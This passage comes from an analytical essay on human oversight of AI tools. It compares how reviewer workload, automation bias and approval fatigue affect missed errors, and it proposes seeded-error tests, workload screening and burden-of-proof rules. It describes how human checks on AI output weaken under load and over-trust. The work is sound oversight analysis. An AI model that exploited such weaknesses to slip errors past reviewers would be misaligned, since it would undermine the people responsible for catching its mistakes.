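Siddique is much more pessimistic about *c*. In his example, an engineer alone finds 85% of safety issues and the AI alone finds 65%, so *c* must be at least 57% for the AI not to make things worse. But the engineer reads the AI's analysis first, thinks of fewer alternatives, spends most of the time checking what the AI found, drops some findings that contradict it and has less time overall. Multiplying these effects brings *c* below 9%, and the two together find only 68% of issues. With *c* that low, the AI alone would have to find about 84% of issues to avoid making things worse (the paper says 74%, which doesn't fit its own formula).

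These numbers are illustrative, as Siddique says, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. But a team can measure *c* with seeded errors that the tool doesn't flag. Until it does, it can only guess that the tool compensates for the added load.

An average gain can hide harm in cases where the tool is wrong, as with the nurses who saw AI predictions. Stein cites an experiment in which accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased advice hardly helped, and accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

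### Whether the load fades with practice

New tools take time to learn, so extra work in the first month may be gone by the sixth. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate what a search engine returns, but must authorise an agent's actions and keep track of a long plan as it runs. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. That second argument is weaker for a drafting tool that stays much the same for a year.

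Review time may fall because the reviewer has learned where errors tend to be, or because she has stopped looking for them. Stein warns that how well people oversee a new tool may not predict how well they oversee it two years later. Siddique conjectures that AI narrows people's thinking most when it is new, less as they learn to compensate, and perhaps more again when they become complacent.

Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. Suppose our reviewer's time falls from 8 minutes per item to 6 over three months. If she still catches 90% of seeded errors, practice has saved her 80 minutes a day, but if she catches only 70%, she is probably checking less. An organisation can reasonably treat the early added workload as temporary if it limits the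 volume at first and sets a date for this test.

### Effort that helps reviewers think

Designers sometimes add work on purpose. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think for themselves, such as recording their own answer before they see the AI's. Siddique cites research in which such steps significantly reduced over-reliance on AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend several, including asking "what evidence would change your mind?", though they note that users may prefer systems without them. If all added time counted as a loss of safety, designers would have a reason to leave these steps out.

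The effort a forcing function requires may depend more on the task than on the function's design. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several designs with people who used AI for writing. Their reported mental load differed significantly between tasks but not between designs. This doesn't prove that the designs were equally demanding, but it gives developers little reason to reject a more effective one for fear of overloading people.

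On the recording view, forced deliberation is acceptable if the developer reports the extra time and shows that it prevents errors. It is more of a problem on the margin view, because even useful extra work takes up the reviewer's spare time. Suppose 10 of our reviewer's original 40 items affect safety, and writing her own assessment first takes 4 extra minutes for each. Her occupancy rises from 80% to 90%, and her employer would have to remove five ordinary items a day to restore her margin. Stein accepts that such checks take a lot of time and would require them only for findings that matter to safety.

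### Adding staff

Hiring more reviewers can compensate for added work. If a tool doubles the number of items and the employer doubles the number of equally capable reviewers, each reviewer has as much spare time as before. To preserve that time, the employer has to keep the extra reviewers even once the tool seems reliable and their salaries seem wasteful.

Extra staff help less when they double-check the same items. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag. Each reviewer may assume someone else has checked. In the same experiment, people made fewer errors when they felt personally accountable, so making one person clearly responsible for each item may help more than a second check. But the interviews in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* showed that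 accountability also takes effort.

Hiring also doesn't restore skills that reviewers lose through lack of practice. Stein and Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers regularly do some of the work without AI.

### Keeping the label meaningful

If every extra click counts as a loss of safety, reviewers and managers will soon ignore the label, as people ignore a constant alarm. The nuclear industry avoids this by first screening changes for adverse effects. In one of NEI's examples, replacing a valve's control knob with a touch screen isn't adverse, because operators can adjust the valve as well as before. In another, a new display requires four actions to do what one switch used to do. This isn't adverse either, because what matters is the effect on the job the equipment has to do.

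The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also screens changes to the actions that plant operators must take. It assesses how much the action affects risk, then decides how thorough the human-factors review should be. An organisation could do the same with AI, assessing two extra minutes of work on a bridge calculation but not on a brochure.

Screening can miss mental work, which is harder to see than a new switch. NRC staff commenting on a draft of NEI's guidance asked how the process would identify cognitive problems as well as problems with the physical interface. Screening can also miss gradual increases in workload. If five changes each add 12 minutes of work to our reviewer's 400-minute day, each takes only 3% of her time, but together they raise her occupancy from 80% to 95%. The organisation should therefore screen her total workload as well as each change.

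### Four combinations of load and errors

These invented cases show what each view implies when a tool changes a reviewer's occupancy and the number of errors they miss. Without the tool, the reviewer has an occupancy of 80% and misses 0.2 errors a day.

| Case | Occupancy | Misses per day | Recording view | Outcome view | Margin view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load up, errors up | 120% | 0.8 | Loss | Loss, once someone measures it | Loss |
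| Load up, errors down | 95% | 0.1 | Increase to justify; fewer misses may do so | Gain | Fewer misses, but less reserve for busy days |
| Load down, errors up | 40% | 0.8 | No increase to record | Loss | Loss only if margin includes attention and skill |
| Load down, errors down | 60% | 0.1 | No increase to record | Gain | Gain, if she keeps the spare time |

When workload and errors both rise, the views agree that safety has fallen but differ on when to act. The extra work is visible before the tool goes into use, but detecting a fall in a reviewer's catch rate from 90% to 80% takes about 200 seeded errors, even if the team already has an equally good measurement from before the tool was introduced. At one seeded error a day, that takes 200 working days, during which about 120 extra real errors get through.

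The disagreement is sharpest when a tool increases workload but reduces errors. Suppose one item in 20 contains an error, and a tool raises a reviewer's time per item from 8 minutes to 9.5 and the share of errors she catches from 90% to 95%. On an ordinary day with 40 items, she misses half as many errors with the tool. On a busy day with 50 items, she could just finish without the tool and would miss 0.25 errors on average. With the tool, she has time for only 42 items. If the other eight go out unread, about 0.5 errors get through on average.

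The tool still reduces total misses unless more than about 28% of days are busy. The outcome view is therefore right that organisations shouldn't reject the tool just because it adds work, but the margin view is also right that they should plan for busy days, perhaps by holding unread items until the next morning.

A rule based only on workload fails when workload falls but errors rise. The reviewer may be bored, out of practice or too trusting, and her lighter workload makes the arrangement look safer than it is. She may need more to do. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, notes that too much checking and too little stimulation can affect the same person on the same day, and that they call for almost opposite responses.

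When a tool reduces both workload and errors, as in mammography screening, it seems safer on every view. But the reviewer's employer may fill the time she gained with other work. On the margin view, the employer should count that new work as a separate loss of safety, even though the tool didn't cause it.

### Who has to prove what

On the recording view, the developer has to report how much checking the tool requires, and the deployer has to justify that work before anyone uses the tool. Gathering this evidence takes relatively little effort, because a short trial can show whether items take much longer to check. However, the justification could become a form that nobody reads.

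On the outcome view, a lot depends on whether critics must show that misses rose or the deployer must rule out a serious rise. Critics will usually fail to show a rise, because the deployer holds the data and missed errors are hard to find. If the deployer must show that performance is no worse than an agreed limit, as in the tender study, weak evidence counts against the tool. According to Ohio State University, Mike Rayo, who helped develop joint activity testing, says that safety-critical industries deserve tests of people and AI together in a range of challenging cases.

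On the margin view, the developer should specify the highest load at which people can still oversee the tool, and the deployer should show that its reviewers stay within that limit. Similarly, Mitchell and colleagues would have developers build tools that support careful review, and deployers organise breaks, rotation and training and remove targets that reward volume. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just a reviewer's presence. A deployer could test for this ability by planting errors on the busiest days.

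Developers of AI agents can't easily claim they didn't foresee the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, both of which offer agents, identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

US negligence law can instead treat the reviewer's effort as part of the burden of preventing harm. An article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology uses the Learned Hand formula, under which someone is negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. For a hospital that uses AI to find tumours, the burden includes the time and mental effort doctors spend verifying the AI's output.

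A formula that weighs the cost of checking against the harm it prevents can reward tools that are hard to check. Suppose full checking costs a hospital $100,000 a year and prevents $150,000 of expected harm, so the formula requires it. If a new version of the tool doubles the cost of checking to $200,000 and the expected harm stays the same, the formula no longer requires full checking. The hospital would have a lower duty of care because the tool had become harder to check. A court could avoid this result by also asking whether the developer could have made the output easier to check by spending less than the extra $100,000.

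Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that collecting the evidence by tracking review times and overrides is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge reviewers' performance. Reviewers who know this may leave items open on the screen to look thorough, which would make the data useless for assessing safety.

The deployer knows how many items arrive and how many hours its reviewers have, while the developer is better placed to test how long the output takes to check. It seems fair to ask each for that part of the evidence. If occupancy is above 100%, the reviewers can't do all the checks on which the safety case relies, so nobody should have to prove that misses have risen.
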